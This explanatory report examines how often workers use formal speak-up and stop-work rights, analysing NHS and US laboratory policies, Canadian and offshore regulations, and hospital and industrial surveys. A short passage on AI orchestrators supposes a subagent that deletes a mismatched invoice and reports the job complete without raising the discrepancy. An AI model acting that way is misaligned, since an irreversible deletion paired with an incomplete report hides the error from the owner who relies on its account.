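# Evidence that formal speak-up and stop-work rights often go unused

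## Speak-up rights, stop-work authority and how non-use is measured

Many hospitals give their staff a speak-up right, which is a written permission or duty to raise a safety concern with a colleague, a superior or a designated office. Many laboratories, drilling firms and building contractors go further and grant stop-work authority, which is a written permission, and often also a duty, for any worker to halt a job they think is unsafe. Both rest on the idea that the people nearest to a hazard often see it before anyone in charge does, and both fail if those people keep quiet. How often that happens is hard to measure, partly because the written rights differ a good deal from one another, and partly because most organisations count only the times when somebody acted.

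### What the texts promise and what they demand

The right to speak up in England's National Health Service does not include authority to stop work. NHS England's *Freedom to Speak Up policy for the NHS* (2022) is a minimum standard that every organisation providing NHS care must adopt. It covers anyone who works in NHS healthcare, including volunteers, students and former workers, and lets them speak up about anything that gets in the way of patient care or affects their working life. They can do so openly, confidentially or anonymously, to a line manager, the patient safety team, human resources, an outside regulator or a Freedom to Speak Up Guardian (a designated person who supports people with concerns and sees that they get an answer). The employer promises them thanks, feedback and no mistreatment.

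The policy invites workers to speak up but does not require them to, and speaking up does not give them the power to halt an operation. The promise of no mistreatment also has limited legal backing. A worker who suffers for speaking up can claim compensation under the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, but only by meeting what NHS England describes as very specific criteria about who spoke, about what and to whom.

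SLAC's *Stop Work Procedure* (2025) gives every worker at the US national accelerator laboratory "the authority and responsibility to stop work for conditions that threaten imminent danger". Someone who sees such a danger warns whoever is at risk and asks the person doing the work to stop. That person must stop safely, even if the hazard is only perceived, and the two then discuss it. They can settle a small matter on the spot or take it to a supervisor. If the danger is imminent, the supervisor reports it by phone and starts a form, and the job cannot restart until five officials have signed, from the building manager up to an associate laboratory director. One worker can therefore stop a job in seconds, but everyone on the crew knows that restarting it may take much longer.

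Stop-work authority usually comes with a promise of no reprisal. Berkeley Lab, another US national laboratory, gives all its personnel the right and responsibility to stop work "without fear of retaliation". On a poster, the US Department of Energy tells employees that it expects them to stop or refuse unsafe work, and promises them no reprisal from management or co-workers. The promise about co-workers is harder to keep. The Bureau of Reclamation, the US federal agency that runs dams and water projects in the West, defines reprisal as restraint, interference, coercion or discrimination against an employee for exercising their safety rights, which does not clearly cover a crew's irritation at losing an afternoon of work.

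A worker can also stop without ending the job, by handing it over to someone better equipped to do it. An apprentice who leaves the repair of a live electrical panel to the electrician has stopped work in this sense.

### A policy, a right to refuse and a required programme

People tend to run together three different legal arrangements here.

Stop-work authority granted by company policy is a promise from the employer, so its value depends largely on that employer. Roy Maurer, writing for the human resources association SHRM in 2015, explained that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, does not require stop-work programmes. It only encourages them in firms that want to join its scheme for exemplary employers. Employers have a general legal duty to keep worksites free of hazards, but in Maurer's account that duty gives employees no power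 to stop work. OSHA's advice to a worried employee was to tell the employer and, if that failed, to file a complaint.

A worker's legal right to refuse dangerous work does not depend on the employer's approval. Under section 128 of the *Canada Labour Code* (1985), for example, employees in federally regulated workplaces may refuse to use a machine, work in a place or perform an activity if they have reasonable cause to believe that it is a danger. The Code, as quoted by the Canadian union PSAC, defines danger as a hazard that one could reasonably expect to be an imminent or serious threat to life or health before anyone can correct it. Employees may not refuse if that would directly endanger someone else or if the danger is a normal condition of the job. On a ship or aircraft in operation, the person in charge decides.

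The employee must report the refusal without delay, and the employer must investigate immediately, in the employee's presence. If the two still disagree, the matter goes to the workplace committee or a safety representative, and then to a federal official. The employee can keep refusing until that official declines to investigate or rules against the employee, who then has ten days to appeal. Workers idled by the stoppage normally receive their pay until work resumes or the shift ends. The employer may recover that pay from anyone who refused knowing there were no grounds to do so.

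The Code's right to refuse is weaker than stop-work authority because it gets the worker who refuses out of danger without necessarily halting the job. While the official investigates, the employer may give the same task to another qualified worker if the employer has reasonable grounds to believe that the replacement will be safe. The employer must first tell the replacement about the refusal and the reasons for it.

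Some laws oblige employers to have a stop-work programme. Offshore oil and gas operators in US federal waters have had to run one since 2013 under section 250.1930 of *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, published in the eCFR, the government's online text of the regulations. Their procedures must give all personnel, including contractors, "the responsibility and authority, without fear of reprisal" to stop work or decline a task when there is an imminent risk of death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. Anyone who receives the order to stop must comply immediately. Work resumes when the person with final authority on the facility decides that the danger is absent or over, and that decision must be recorded in writing. Operators must also train every newcomer in the procedure, review it at every safety meeting and include it in every written job safety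 analysis.

The regulator can enforce these requirements with outside audits, civil penalties and, ultimately, disqualification of the operator. But inspectors can most easily check that the programme exists and that the training took place. Section 250.1930 does not require a record of hazards that workers noticed but did not act on, and it probably could not.

The arrangements overlap in practice. SLAC's procedure is an employer's document, but it cites a federal rule for Department of Energy sites that itself gives workers the right to decline a task and the right to stop work.

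### From hazard to result

Voice is raising a concern, question or idea with someone who could act on it. Silence is knowingly holding back a concern. A nurse who never noticed the wrong dose was not silent in this sense, because she had no concern to hold back. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals* (Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen, 2014), a review of 26 studies, treats perceiving a risk as a precondition of speaking up.

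A right on paper helps only if someone notices a hazard, judges it worth raising, and raises it or stops the job, and someone then acts on it. The table follows 100 hazards through these steps, using invented numbers.

| Link in the chain | Hazards (invented) | Share of the previous link |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 100 | |
| Noticed | 60 | 60% |
| Judged worth raising | 40 | 67% |
| Raised, or job stopped | 16 | 40% |
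| Acted on | 12 | 75% |

The use rate is the share of occasions on which a person noticed a problem worth raising and did raise it or stop the job:

use rate = (raised or stopped) ÷ (noticed and judged worth raising) = 16 ÷ 40 = 40%

Workers stay silent about the other 24 problems. Only 12 of the 100 hazards get dealt with, and silence accounts for 24 of the remaining 88. If a programme raised the use rate to 100% and changed nothing else, workers would raise all 40 problems, managers would act on three quarters of them, and 70 hazards would remain. This is why an employer can improve the use rate a great deal and see a disappointing change in accidents.

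The measured rate of speaking up depends on the denominator. If 100 hazards are present, and staff notice 60 and speak up about 16, the rate is 16% of all hazards but 27% of those noticed. Researchers who plant an error in a simulation know how many hazards were present, but may not know who noticed them. Staff surveys, including the hospital surveys in which few respondents report confronting a colleague, cover only problems that people noticed and remember. A simulation and a survey can therefore produce very different percentages even when people are equally willing to speak up.

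The example also assumes one witness per hazard. If three people noticed the same hazard and each independently had a 40% chance of speaking up, there would be a 78% chance that at least one of them would speak (1 − 0.6³). Their decisions are probably not independent, since people are less likely to step in when others are present. Still, a low use rate per person does not necessarily mean that most hazards go unmentioned.

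"Worth raising" is the most ambiguous phrase in the chain. It should mean that the problem is serious enough to raise, but respondents can easily read it as meaning that raising the problem is worth the trouble. In the model that Okuyama and colleagues adapted from research on employees in general, a person with a concern weighs whether speaking would have any effect and whether it would be safe. Futility is the belief that speaking up would change nothing. Psychological safety is the shared belief that one can speak up in a team without punishment or humiliation. Suppose a nurse sees a serious error and says nothing because the surgeon never listens. If a survey later asks whether she had a concern worth raising, she may answer no, because raising it would have been pointless. The survey then leaves her out of the denominator, and this inflates the measured use rate most in the places where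 futility is worst.

*Walking the Plank* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2019) directly measured how often people with a safety concern spoke up. The researchers invited people to what looked like a study of creativity. In their second study, participants read that a plank laid across two chairs could hold only 42 kg, and then a research assistant prepared to sit on it. (It could actually hold at least 125 kg.) The researchers recorded who objected and afterwards asked who had been concerned. Of the 68 participants analysed, 28 said they had been concerned, and 12 of those 28 had spoken up, a use rate of 43%. Another eight spoke up but reported no concern. Without the question about concern, the researchers would have had only the cruder figure of 20 out of 68, or 29%.

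The 43% is imprecise because it comes from only 28 people, and the margin of error runs from about 24% to 62%. The question also came afterwards, so some who had kept quiet may have decided by then that they were never really worried. Most of the participants were students, and none had a written right to speak up or stop anything, so the experiment is evidence about speaking up in general. More important for measurement, 23% of participants misreported what they had done only minutes earlier, mostly by claiming to have spoken up. If that carries over to hospitals and drilling rigs, surveys will tend to overstate how often people use these rights.

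Even when someone speaks up, those in power may not listen. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) studied cockpit voice recordings in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* and concluded that speaking up to those in power is not enough, because their response also matters. Accident recordings can't be used to measure how often people speak up on ordinary flights, since they leave out every flight on which someone spoke up, someone listened and no accident followed.

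### Why a count of stops is not enough

Firms usually have a count of stops but rarely a use rate, meaning the share of noticed hazards that led workers to stop a job. In *Stop-work authority*, an article in the trade magazine Safety+Health, a vice president of the drilling and remediation firm Cascade Environmental says the company averages about 30 stops a year. A safety chief at the oil services firm Baker Hughes reports that employees stopped work on customers' well sites over process safety risks 50 times in one year, up 84%, and praises their courage. Courage may explain the rise, but so could more jobs, more dangerous jobs or better record-keeping, and the article doesn't give the number of hazards crews noticed in either year.

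A safety manager whom Maurer interviewed for SHRM sees high counts as a warning sign, because a firm whose workers have to stop jobs all the time has "bigger safety problems to deal with". A high count can also mean that workers readily use their authority, so the count alone is hard to interpret. Suppose two sites each record eight stops in a year, but workers noticed ten problems worth a stop at one site and a hundred at the other. The use rates are 80% and 8%, but their annual reports would show the same count. A site with no stops may be very safe, or its workers may be staying silent.

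Firms also disagree on what counts as a stop. A safety manager in the Safety+Health article includes cases as small as moving a tripping hazard. SLAC's form is for imminent danger or cases where management asks for one, so a count of the forms would miss stops that two colleagues settled between themselves. Departments also need to keep completed forms for only 90 days. Incentives can change the count too. Cascade, for example, rewards good use of the authority with "Cascade Coins". Official counts of work refusals also lack a denominator.

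### Orchestrators, subagents and escalation channels

Some AI systems now divide work much as a crew does. An AI agent called the orchestrator splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents, called subagents. An escalation channel lets an agent pause and raise a concern with a higher agent or a responsible human. Suppose an orchestrator tidying a small firm's accounts tells a subagent to delete the duplicate invoices in a folder. Two of the "duplicates" have the same number but different amounts. If the subagent notices, it can use an escalation channel to ask which one is correct. But if it deletes one and reports the task complete, the owner can't tell from the tidy folder whether it missed the mismatch or noticed it and carried on.

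## Surveys of hospital staff

Most of the commonly quoted figures on silence in hospitals come from questionnaires in which nurses and doctors report whether a colleague gave cause for concern over the past weeks or years, and whether they did anything about it. The best-known results come from three linked American surveys, from 2005, 2010 and 2026. The share of staff who had fully discussed the problem with the colleague responsible ranged from almost none to about half, depending on the year and the problem. In a Swiss survey from 2018, more than four in five respondents had voiced a safety concern in the previous four weeks. These results seem to conflict mainly because the surveys count different things as speaking up.

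All of these results concern speaking up in general. Respondents reported what they did about a problem, regardless of their formal rights, so the surveys are only indirect evidence of whether staff use those rights.

### Silence Kills, 2005

The series began when the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses (AACN) commissioned VitalSmarts, a training company now called Crucial Learning, to study difficult conversations in hospitals. For *Silence Kills*, Maxfield, Grenny and colleagues (2005) surveyed 1,143 nurses, 106 physicians, 266 other clinical-care staff and 175 administrators at 13 US hospitals. (These figures add up to 1,690, although they reported a total of more than 1,700.) They asked about seven problems with colleagues: broken rules, mistakes, lack of support, incompetence, poor teamwork, disrespect and micromanagement. The results for incompetence became the best known.

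| Respondents | Whose competence they doubted | Had the doubt | Had told that person in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses and other clinical staff | A peer | 53% | 12% |
| Nurses and other clinical staff | A physician | 34% | under 1% |
| Physicians | A nurse or other clinical colleague | 81% | 8% |
| Physicians | Another physician | 68% | under 1% |

Physicians had more doubts than nurses but were no more likely to voice them. Rank alone can't explain this silence, because physicians rarely shared their doubts even with other physicians.

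The use rate implied by these pairs (the share of noticed problems that people raise) depends on what the last column is a percentage of. If it covers only the people with a doubt, then just 12% of the nurses and clinical staff who doubted a peer had told that peer in full. If it covers everyone who answered, the rate among the doubters is 12 ÷ 53, or about 23%, which is still low.

The physicians' figures also come from very few people. About 72 of the 106 doubted another physician, and one person out of 72 would be 1.4%. So "under 1%" means that none of them had told the colleague in full or, if the percentage covers all 106, that at most one had. If the true rate were 4%, a sample of 72 would still give zero about one time in twenty.

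Incompetence is also an odd basis for a general claim about silence. Telling colleagues that they are not good enough at their job is much harder than telling them that they have picked up the wrong vial. Doubts about competence build up over months, usually without a moment when someone has to voice them, and the person best placed to deal with them may be a department head. A nurse who thinks a surgeon's skills are slipping has good reasons not to confront him about it before an operation. The same nurse might still interrupt him at once if he were about to operate on the wrong leg, and the "under 1%" figure gives very little idea of how often nurses speak up in such cases.

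### The Silent Treatment, 2010

The second survey, Crucial Learning's *The Silent Treatment*, covered only nurses. AACN and the Association of periOperative Registered Nurses (AORN), whose members work in and around operating rooms, emailed their members a link to one of two questionnaires. One collected stories from 2,383 nurses, and the other collected ratings from 4,235, including 832 managers.

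The story questionnaire dealt with safety tools, such as surgical checklists and drug-interaction warnings. Among the nurses, 85% said that such a tool had at least once warned them of a problem that the team might otherwise have missed, and 58% had been in a situation where it was unsafe to speak up about the warning or they could not get others to listen. That 58% amounts to 69% of the nurses whom a tool had ever warned.

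This result combines people who kept quiet with people who spoke up without effect, although it is often read as a measure of silence. Some of the stories are plainly about people who spoke up. In one, staff noticed during the checklist that the consent form and the scheduled operation named different sides of the body. They tried to stop the surgeon, who told them the form was wrong and carried on, although the patient had confirmed what the form said. Neither the supervisor nor the anaesthetist backed them. The failure in this case came after staff spoke up, when someone in charge needed to act.

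Two other stories bear more directly on stop-work authority. In both, a physician putting a line into a patient at the bedside refused the full sterile barrier that the checklist required. In the first, the nurse objected and was ridiculed, and the line went in anyway because, she wrote, "Hospital does not allow RN to stop procedure". In the second, the nurse offered the barrier again but did not feel empowered to halt the procedure. She later told the unit manager, who did nothing. The first nurse had no authority to stop the procedure. The second may or may not have had formal authority, but it would have made little difference if she didn't feel able to use it.

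The ratings questionnaire produced the percentages that most people cite. It covered dangerous shortcuts (a colleague who fails to check patients' armbands, for instance), incompetence and disrespect, and it asked what the respondent had done about the one colleague who worried them most under each heading. These are the answers of the staff nurses, without the managers:

| Concern | Work with such colleagues | Told the colleague in full | Told the colleague, but held something back | Told their manager |
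|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous shortcuts | 84% | 31% | 17% | 41% |
| Incompetence | 82% | 21% | 11% | 48% |
| Disrespect | 85% | 24% | 16% | 49% |

Some press reports gave much lower figures. Becker's Hospital Review, citing a press release, reported that only 17% of nurses shared their concerns about shortcuts, 11% spoke to the colleague they considered incompetent and 16% confronted a disrespectful one. All three numbers match the share of nurses who spoke to the colleague but held something back, so someone seems to have presented this group as everyone who spoke up. *The Silent Treatment* (2011), the study team's own article in the magazine PSQH, gives 31%, 21% and 24% for nurses who shared their full concerns. In total, 48% of nurses had said something to the colleague about shortcuts, 32% about incompetence and 40% about disrespect, which is two and a half to three times the press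 figures.

The last column of the table matters more because telling a manager is also a way of speaking up, and a manager can act on the concern. The headline figure of 69% who did not speak up about shortcuts includes nurses who told their manager but not the colleague. The published percentages don't show how many nurses told both, so the share who told neither can only be given as a range. For shortcuts, it is 52% if every nurse who told her manager also spoke to the colleague, and 11% if no nurse told both. The same calculation gives 20% to 52% for incompetence and 11% to 51% for disrespect. Some of these nurses may have filed an incident report or gone to a senior doctor, so the share who told nobody could be lower still.

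Crucial Learning responds that telling a manager often leads nowhere. Of the nurse managers in the survey, 41% had spoken up to the person whose shortcuts endangered patients most, 28% to the person whose lack of skill endangered them most, and 35% to the most disrespectful person. If managers avoid these conversations too, a concern passed up to them may go no further. This is a fair worry, but the evidence for it is indirect. The managers were answering about the colleague who troubled them most, not about what they had done with concerns that nurses brought to them. A manager can also act on a complaint without a confrontation, by changing a rota or arranging supervision.

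Whether a report to the manager should count as speaking up depends on how soon harm could occur. If a colleague is about to give a drug without checking the armband, telling the manager the next morning does nothing for that patient, and it is reasonable to say that the nurse was silent when it mattered. If the colleague is behind on current practice, the manager may be the right person to tell. The survey applied the strict measure to both kinds of problem, although that measure suits only the first.

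Crucial Learning compared nurses surveyed in 2010 with the critical care and surgical nurses surveyed in 2005, and found that the share who reported speaking up had risen from between 10% and 12% to between 21% and 31%. It considered this real progress and suggested that hospitals' efforts to build a safety culture might have caused it. Comparing similar wards was sensible, since 87% of the 2010 nurses worked in operating rooms, intensive care and other high-pressure units, but the two surveys recruited nurses differently. The 2005 researchers picked nurses at random within the hospitals that took part. The 2010 respondents belonged to a professional association and chose to answer its email, so they may well be more outspoken than their colleagues. Some of the rise could be genuine, but these two samples can't show how much.

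### Silence Kills 2.0, 2026

The third survey covered more than 3,500 clinicians and healthcare administrators, and its results appeared in the May 2026 issue of the *American Journal of Critical Care*. AACN's press release, *Cultures of Silence Threaten Patient Safety, Innovation* (2026), reports that 32% of respondents speak up when they witness potentially harmful behaviour by colleagues, up from 10% in 2005. It also reports that 47% of those who witness broken rules confront the person directly and express their concerns completely, as do 53% of those who witness mistakes.

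The 32% figure is probably lower than the other two, which are both about half, because it covers every problem in the survey, while they cover the two that are easiest to raise. The survey covered the seven original kinds of trouble and an eighth, bias at work. The release doesn't explain how the 32% was calculated. If it is a plain average over the original seven, their percentages would add up to 224. Broken rules and mistakes would account for 100 of that, and the remaining five would average about 25%, close to the 21% and 24% that nurses reported for incompetence and disrespect in 2010. If so, staff confront colleagues about broken rules and mistakes about twice as often as about ability, manners or teamwork.

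Averaging is only one way to combine several answers into a single figure, and the choice of method can change the result a great deal. In the 2010 results, the rates of full disclosure for the three concerns were 31%, 21% and 24%, an average of 25%. Crucial Learning also reported that 9% of the staff nurses had spoken up in all three situations and 14% in two. If all these figures are percentages of the same group of nurses, another 21% must have spoken up in exactly one situation, so 44% spoke up at least once. The headline figure could therefore have been 9%, 25% or 44%. Comparing the 10% from 2005 with the 32% from 2026 means little unless both were calculated the same way.

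The samples also differ. In 2005, two thirds of the respondents were nurses, and all of the staff came from 13 hospitals. AACN's *Silence Kills 2.0* (2026), a conference session summary, describes the new respondents as nurses, providers and leaders from various health systems across the United States. If the new sample had a larger share of senior people, or of staff from organisations interested in communication, the result would be higher even if nobody's behaviour had changed. The size of the new sample is not entirely clear either, because AACN has elsewhere given the same 32% for a study of over 5,000 clinicians.

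Comparing 2026 only with 2005 is also odd, because between 21% and 31% of nurses already reported full disclosure by 2010. If the series shows a trend at all, much of the rise came in the first five years, when the method of recruitment changed. The closest comparison is between 31% for dangerous shortcuts in 2010 and 47% for broken rules in 2026, since dangerous shortcuts are one sort of broken rule and both figures count only full disclosure to the colleague. The increase is sizeable, and staff may have become bolder. But the 2010 figure comes from staff nurses in two associations and the 2026 figure from a mixture of occupations, so it would be rash to put a number on the improvement.

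### What the sponsors sell and what the correlations show

Crucial Learning sells training in difficult conversations. Its sales page, *Strengthen Healthcare Performance*, promotes a course on speaking up in healthcare with the statistic that nearly 7 in 10 caregivers reported remaining silent in critical moments. That figure appears to be the result of subtracting the 32% from 100%. If the new survey uses the same measure as the old one, the 68% counted as silent will include people who took their concern to a manager.

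The sponsors were involved throughout the series. The 2010 study had four authors, of whom two worked for the company, one worked for AACN, and one was the chief executive of AORN. Joseph Grenny, who co-founded the company, also co-led the 2026 research, which appeared in a journal published by AACN. This isn't evidence that anyone tampered with the data, and in 2026 the sponsors announced a large improvement, which a company selling a solution wouldn't obviously want to find. The commercial interest matters more for the choice of measure. Of the possible measures of speaking up, the researchers chose whether people told the colleague everything, face to face, which is the skill the company teaches and also the measure that makes silence look most common.

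The claims about patients need even more caution. AACN reports that people who speak up fully also report better patient safety, but each person supplied both answers, probably at one sitting. A nurse who likes her unit may rate it highly for both candour and safety. Safe, well-run units may also make it easier to speak up. Such a survey cannot distinguish these explanations from the one the sponsors prefer, that speaking up protects patients.

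In the 2010 report, the correlations that matter most, those between support for speaking up and harm, are weak. The researchers counted how many of six kinds of support, such as training, encouragement from colleagues or rewards, each nurse saw at work, and compared that count with the harm she had seen. A correlation of −1 would mean a perfect link between more support and less harm, and 0 would mean no link. The correlation was −0.11 for harm from shortcuts and −0.14 for harm from incompetence, so support accounts for only 1% to 2% of the variation in harm. Both results are statistically significant, but with thousands of respondents almost any link would be.

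The same report also has two measures that don't depend on the nurse's opinion of her workplace: whether her hospital holds Magnet recognition, a national award for nursing excellence, and whether her unit holds AACN's own Beacon award. Both awards were associated with more of the six kinds of support, but neither correlated significantly with harm to patients from shortcuts or incompetence (the four correlations were between 0.00 and −0.05). This suggests that some of the link in the main analysis comes from having the same person judge both the workplace and the harm. It doesn't refute the idea that candour saves patients, because the awards are a rough proxy for a culture of speaking up.

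### A questionnaire that counts any voice

Other surveys use the Speaking Up about Patient Safety Questionnaire, which was designed for acute hospitals. In *Speaking up or remaining silent about patient safety concerns in rehabilitation*, Niederhauser and Schwappach (2022) adapted it for five Swiss rehabilitation clinics. In late 2018, they invited all 1,494 staff with direct patient contact, and 471 took part.

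The questionnaire asks how often in the past four weeks respondents had concerns, spoke up or held back, on a scale from never to more than ten times. In that period, 81% of respondents had a specific concern about patient safety, 83% raised one at least once, and 41% chose at least once not to. Respondents can count a concern as raised no matter whom they told, even if they didn't say everything they thought.

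Of the 471 people, 383 had raised a concern and 187 had withheld one, so at least 99 must have done both within the same month. With this much overlap, it makes little sense to divide hospital staff into those who speak up and those who stay silent.

Fewer staff reported staying silent on the more serious items. Over the four weeks the survey covered, 40% of those who answered had at least once failed to address a colleague who broke an important safety rule, and 23% had at least once stayed silent when they had information that might have prevented a safety incident. Most of them said that it had happened once or twice.

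The share of staff who report speaking up or staying silent "at least once" grows with the period a survey covers. Over a year instead of four weeks, nearly everyone will have done both. The share also grows with exposure. Staff who often cared for patients in need of acute medical treatment scored higher than their colleagues on having concerns, on speaking up and on staying silent. They had more to speak up about, so neither the speaking-up score nor the silence score alone shows how willing they were to speak up.

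The published answers allow a rough estimate of the use rate, the share of occasions on which people spoke up. Multiplying a middle value for each answer band (for example, 1.5 for "1–2 times" and 12 for "more than 10") by the number of people who chose it gives about 1,370 concerns raised in four weeks and about 500 withheld, a use rate of 73%. The least and most favourable readings of each band would put the rate at about 62% and 83%. For colleagues who broke safety rules, the same method gives about 1,030 occasions when the respondent addressed the person and 510 when they didn't, or 67%. That is well above the 47% who fully confront people over broken rules in Silence Kills 2.0, but the gap between the two traditions looks much smaller here than in the headline figures.

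The answers behind these estimates are not entirely consistent. The respondents reported about 1,380 concerns, but nearly 1,900 occasions on which they either raised or withheld one. And 68% had observed a potentially harmful error, while 80% had addressed one, so at least 46 people must have said that they addressed an error after saying that they had observed none. These discrepancies could arise innocently if, for example, a nurse addressed an error that someone else had noticed, or counted one concern as both raised and withheld on different days. But people also like to remember that they spoke up, even when they didn't, as some participants in the plank experiment did within minutes. If the Swiss staff did the same, the true rate is lower than 73%.

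The clinics' low response rate of 32% adds to the doubt. Staff who care about patient safety are probably more likely to answer a questionnaire about it, and perhaps more likely to speak up, although people fed up with their clinic also have a motive to respond. Only 24 of the respondents were physicians. Rehabilitation clinics are also calmer than the operating rooms and intensive care units where most of the 2010 nurses worked.

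The questionnaire also describes an imagined case, and respondents were less confident that they would speak up in it. In one version, a senior physician on a ward round shakes a patient's hand and then moves to examine the patient's wounds without gloves and without disinfecting his hands again. On a seven-point scale, respondents rated the risk to the patient at 5.3 on average, but their own likelihood of saying something at 4.3, just above the midpoint. Those in higher positions thought they would be more likely to speak up, but rank made no difference to what respondents reported doing in the past four weeks. Senior staff may overestimate their willingness to speak up, or situations this awkward may be rare in a month of ordinary work. A questionnaire that counts all concerns equally mostly records easier situations, so its results tend to suggest that staff speak up freely.

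### How one nurse can be both silent and outspoken

A hypothetical nurse has five concerns in a month. She reminds a colleague to check an armband, questions a dose with the pharmacist and asks a porter to put up a bed rail. She sees a surgeon skip the hand disinfectant and says nothing. Later she mentions to the ward manager her worry that this surgeon is careless in general.

The nurse has spoken up four times out of five. On the Swiss questionnaire, she belongs to both the 83% who spoke up at least once and the 41% who held back at least once. The researchers in the American series would instead ask about the colleague whose shortcuts endanger patients most. For her that is the surgeon, and she has never told him what she thinks, so she would count as silent. Both results are correct, because the American question covers only the hardest conversation in each person's working life, while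 the Swiss one also covers the easy ones. If most concerns are fairly easy to raise and a few are very hard, a hospital full of such nurses would report this mixture of high and low figures.

The Swiss figures, which are mildly reassuring, are the better guide to safety if harm comes mainly from everyday slips that anyone can correct with a word. If a few senior people cause most of the harm, the American figures matter more, because nobody confronts those people. Neither survey measured how dangerous each withheld concern was, so they can't show which is the better guide.

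Lainidi, Kheddache Jendeby and colleagues (2023), in *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare*, examined 76 quantitative studies from 2016 to 2022, with 122,009 participants in total. They found that researchers defined and measured voice and silence in widely differing ways, with no shared theory, and relied heavily on self-reports collected at a single point in time. Most participants were nurses. About half of the participants (60,602) came from one British study by Bilotta and colleagues, which measured voice at the level of whole organisations.

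Many of the instruments in the review measure something other than how often staff stay silent. Some ask about nurses' motives for silence or its causes in an organisation. Others measure openness of communication, safety climate or intention to speak up. A nurse who scores high on a scale of motives recognises reasons for keeping quiet but may seldom act on them. A mean silence score of 3.2 out of 5 could therefore refer to how often people withheld a concern or to how strongly they agreed with a statement about why people might. Only a frequency score can help estimate how often staff use their right to speak up, and the estimate also requires the number of concerns they had.

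Lainidi and colleagues also point out that a low silence score can't be inferred from a high voice score, because staff may speak up on some matters and hold back on others. The Swiss results fit this well. They fit less well with a remark in the same paper's introduction that a growing body of evidence suggests silence is the norm in healthcare. Staff in the Swiss clinics seem to have raised roughly two thirds to three quarters of their concerns, so silence was common there but not the norm.

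The American approach also has some support. One influential definition, by Pinder and Harlos, describes silence as the withholding of "genuine expression", which means a person can say something and still count as silent. The review gives the example of someone who is troubled by a colleague's unprofessional conduct but only makes a neutral remark about workplace behaviour. That person would probably tick "spoke up" on the Swiss questionnaire, even though the colleague may never have realised there was a complaint. Asking about full concerns, as the American approach does, catches such cases.

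But counting staff who did not share their full concerns also includes people who raised a problem tactfully and succeeded. One nurse in the 2010 study saw a surgeon marking the wrong foot while he chatted with the patient. She opened the chart at the consent form and lightly reminded him that they were doing the other foot that day. He was grateful, and she had spared him embarrassment in front of the patient. Whether she shared her full concerns is debatable, since she presumably also disapproved of his marking a foot without checking the chart. But she told him enough, early enough, which was what mattered for the patient. A better questionnaire would ask staff how serious their most recent concern was, whom they told, how soon, and what happened next.

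## Surveys of industrial workers

Unlike most hospital surveys, a 2010 survey of industrial workers asked both how many problems people saw and how many they did something about. Respondents stepped in on about two in five of the unsafe acts they noticed. In other industrial surveys, more than nine in ten workers say they speak up or are comfortable stopping a job. Much of the difference comes from the wording of the questions.

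### The RAD Group survey

The RAD Group, a training and consulting firm in Texas, surveyed more than 2,600 employees online, in 14 countries and 10 languages. Respondents ranged from roustabouts (drilling-rig labourers) to chief operating officers, and two thirds worked in oil and gas services. *Study* (Ragain, Ragain and colleagues, 2011), an article in the trade magazine Drilling Contractor, reported that employees saw about three unsafe acts a week on average and directly intervened in 1.2 of them, or 39%.

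Many of these firms also ask workers to record unsafe acts on observation cards. Respondents said they intervened in 62% of the acts they documented, so their rate for undocumented acts must have been below the overall rate of 39%. The article doesn't give the share of acts they documented, but the rate for undocumented acts would be about 31% if they documented a quarter of the acts they saw and 16% if they documented half.

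The cards may make people speak up, since most companies' card procedures also tell the worker to talk to the person concerned. But workers may also fill in a card because they have just had that conversation, or save the cards for more serious cases.

Respondents said that 79% of interventions changed the other person's behaviour immediately and 48% changed it permanently. The table applies those rates to 100 observed acts.

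| Out of 100 unsafe acts | All observed acts | Acts also documented |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who saw the act intervened | 39 | 62 |
| The behaviour changed at once | 31 | 49 |
| The change lasted | 19 | 30 |

Ragain and colleagues give 32% and 20% for the last two figures in the first column, slightly more than the products of their own percentages. By either calculation, workers stopped about a third of the unsafe acts they saw and brought about lasting change in about a fifth. The second column is based on the assumption that interventions work equally well whether or not anyone fills in a card.

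Of the 69 acts that continued, 61 did so because the witness said nothing, and 8 because the other person ignored what the witness said. If every intervention had worked, workers would have stopped 39 acts instead of 31. If they had intervened every time, with the same success rate, they would have stopped 79.

The RAD Group nevertheless recommends teaching people to intervene more skilfully. It reasons that people keep quiet because they expect to fail, so better technique would also make them speak up more often. The survey answers offer some support for this. About a quarter of respondents said they usually held back because the other person would become defensive or angry, and about a fifth because it would make no difference. Together these groups make up about 44%, so more than half gave some other reason. The firm also infers that the respondents who expected to fail had tried before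 and failed, but workers can expect an angry reaction without ever having provoked one.

### Other people's laziness

Most respondents (82%) said that colleagues who acted unsafely usually did so because they did not want to make the extra effort to do the job the safe way, but only 8% said this of themselves. *A Study of Safety Intervention* (EHS Today, 2011), a second account of the survey by the same four authors, reports that 58.7% put their own unsafe acts down to not realising the act was unsafe, 11.2% to someone rushing them and 10.4% to not knowing the safe way.

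The paper describes this as an example of the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to attribute other people's behaviour to their character and overlook their circumstances. A worker who thinks a colleague is lazy is likely to reproach them, which doesn't help if the colleague lacks the right tool or hasn't seen the danger. This would help explain why respondents met defensiveness in 27% of interventions and anger in 16%.

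Despite the contrast, the 82% of respondents could still be right about their colleagues. People may be reluctant to call themselves lazy, even in an anonymous survey. A small number of habitual corner-cutters may also commit a large share of the unsafe acts that everyone else sees, in which case both answers could be roughly right. Still, if even half of those who claimed ignorance were telling the truth, a brief warning would often have been enough.

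### How much weight the 39% can carry

The RAD Group sells training in how to intervene, so a low rate of intervention helps its business. That does not justify discarding the data, but nobody outside the firm appears to have checked them, and the two articles do not explain how the firm chose the participating companies.

Both figures are also recalled averages, and respondents must have estimated them, because hardly anyone counts the unsafe acts they see in a week. They would probably remember confronting someone better than walking past a colleague without safety glasses, which would make the true rate lower than 39%. Respondents also judged whether their own interventions worked, and they may not know whether a colleague went back to the old habit on another shift.

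This survey bears more directly on formal rights than the hospital surveys do, because 97% of respondents said their company had a policy that allowed them to stop work when they saw something unsafe. But an "intervention" was any direct attempt to change what someone was doing, such as reminding a colleague to clip on a harness, which few firms would record as a stop. The 39% is therefore the rate at which workers spoke up, and the rate at which they formally stopped jobs was presumably much lower.

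That lower rate would not be a fair measure of how workers use stop-work authority either, because many unsafe acts don't warrant stopping work. The RAD Group did not ask workers how often they thought a job should stop. The 39% figure is also not the share of unsafe acts that somebody challenged, since several people may have seen the same act.

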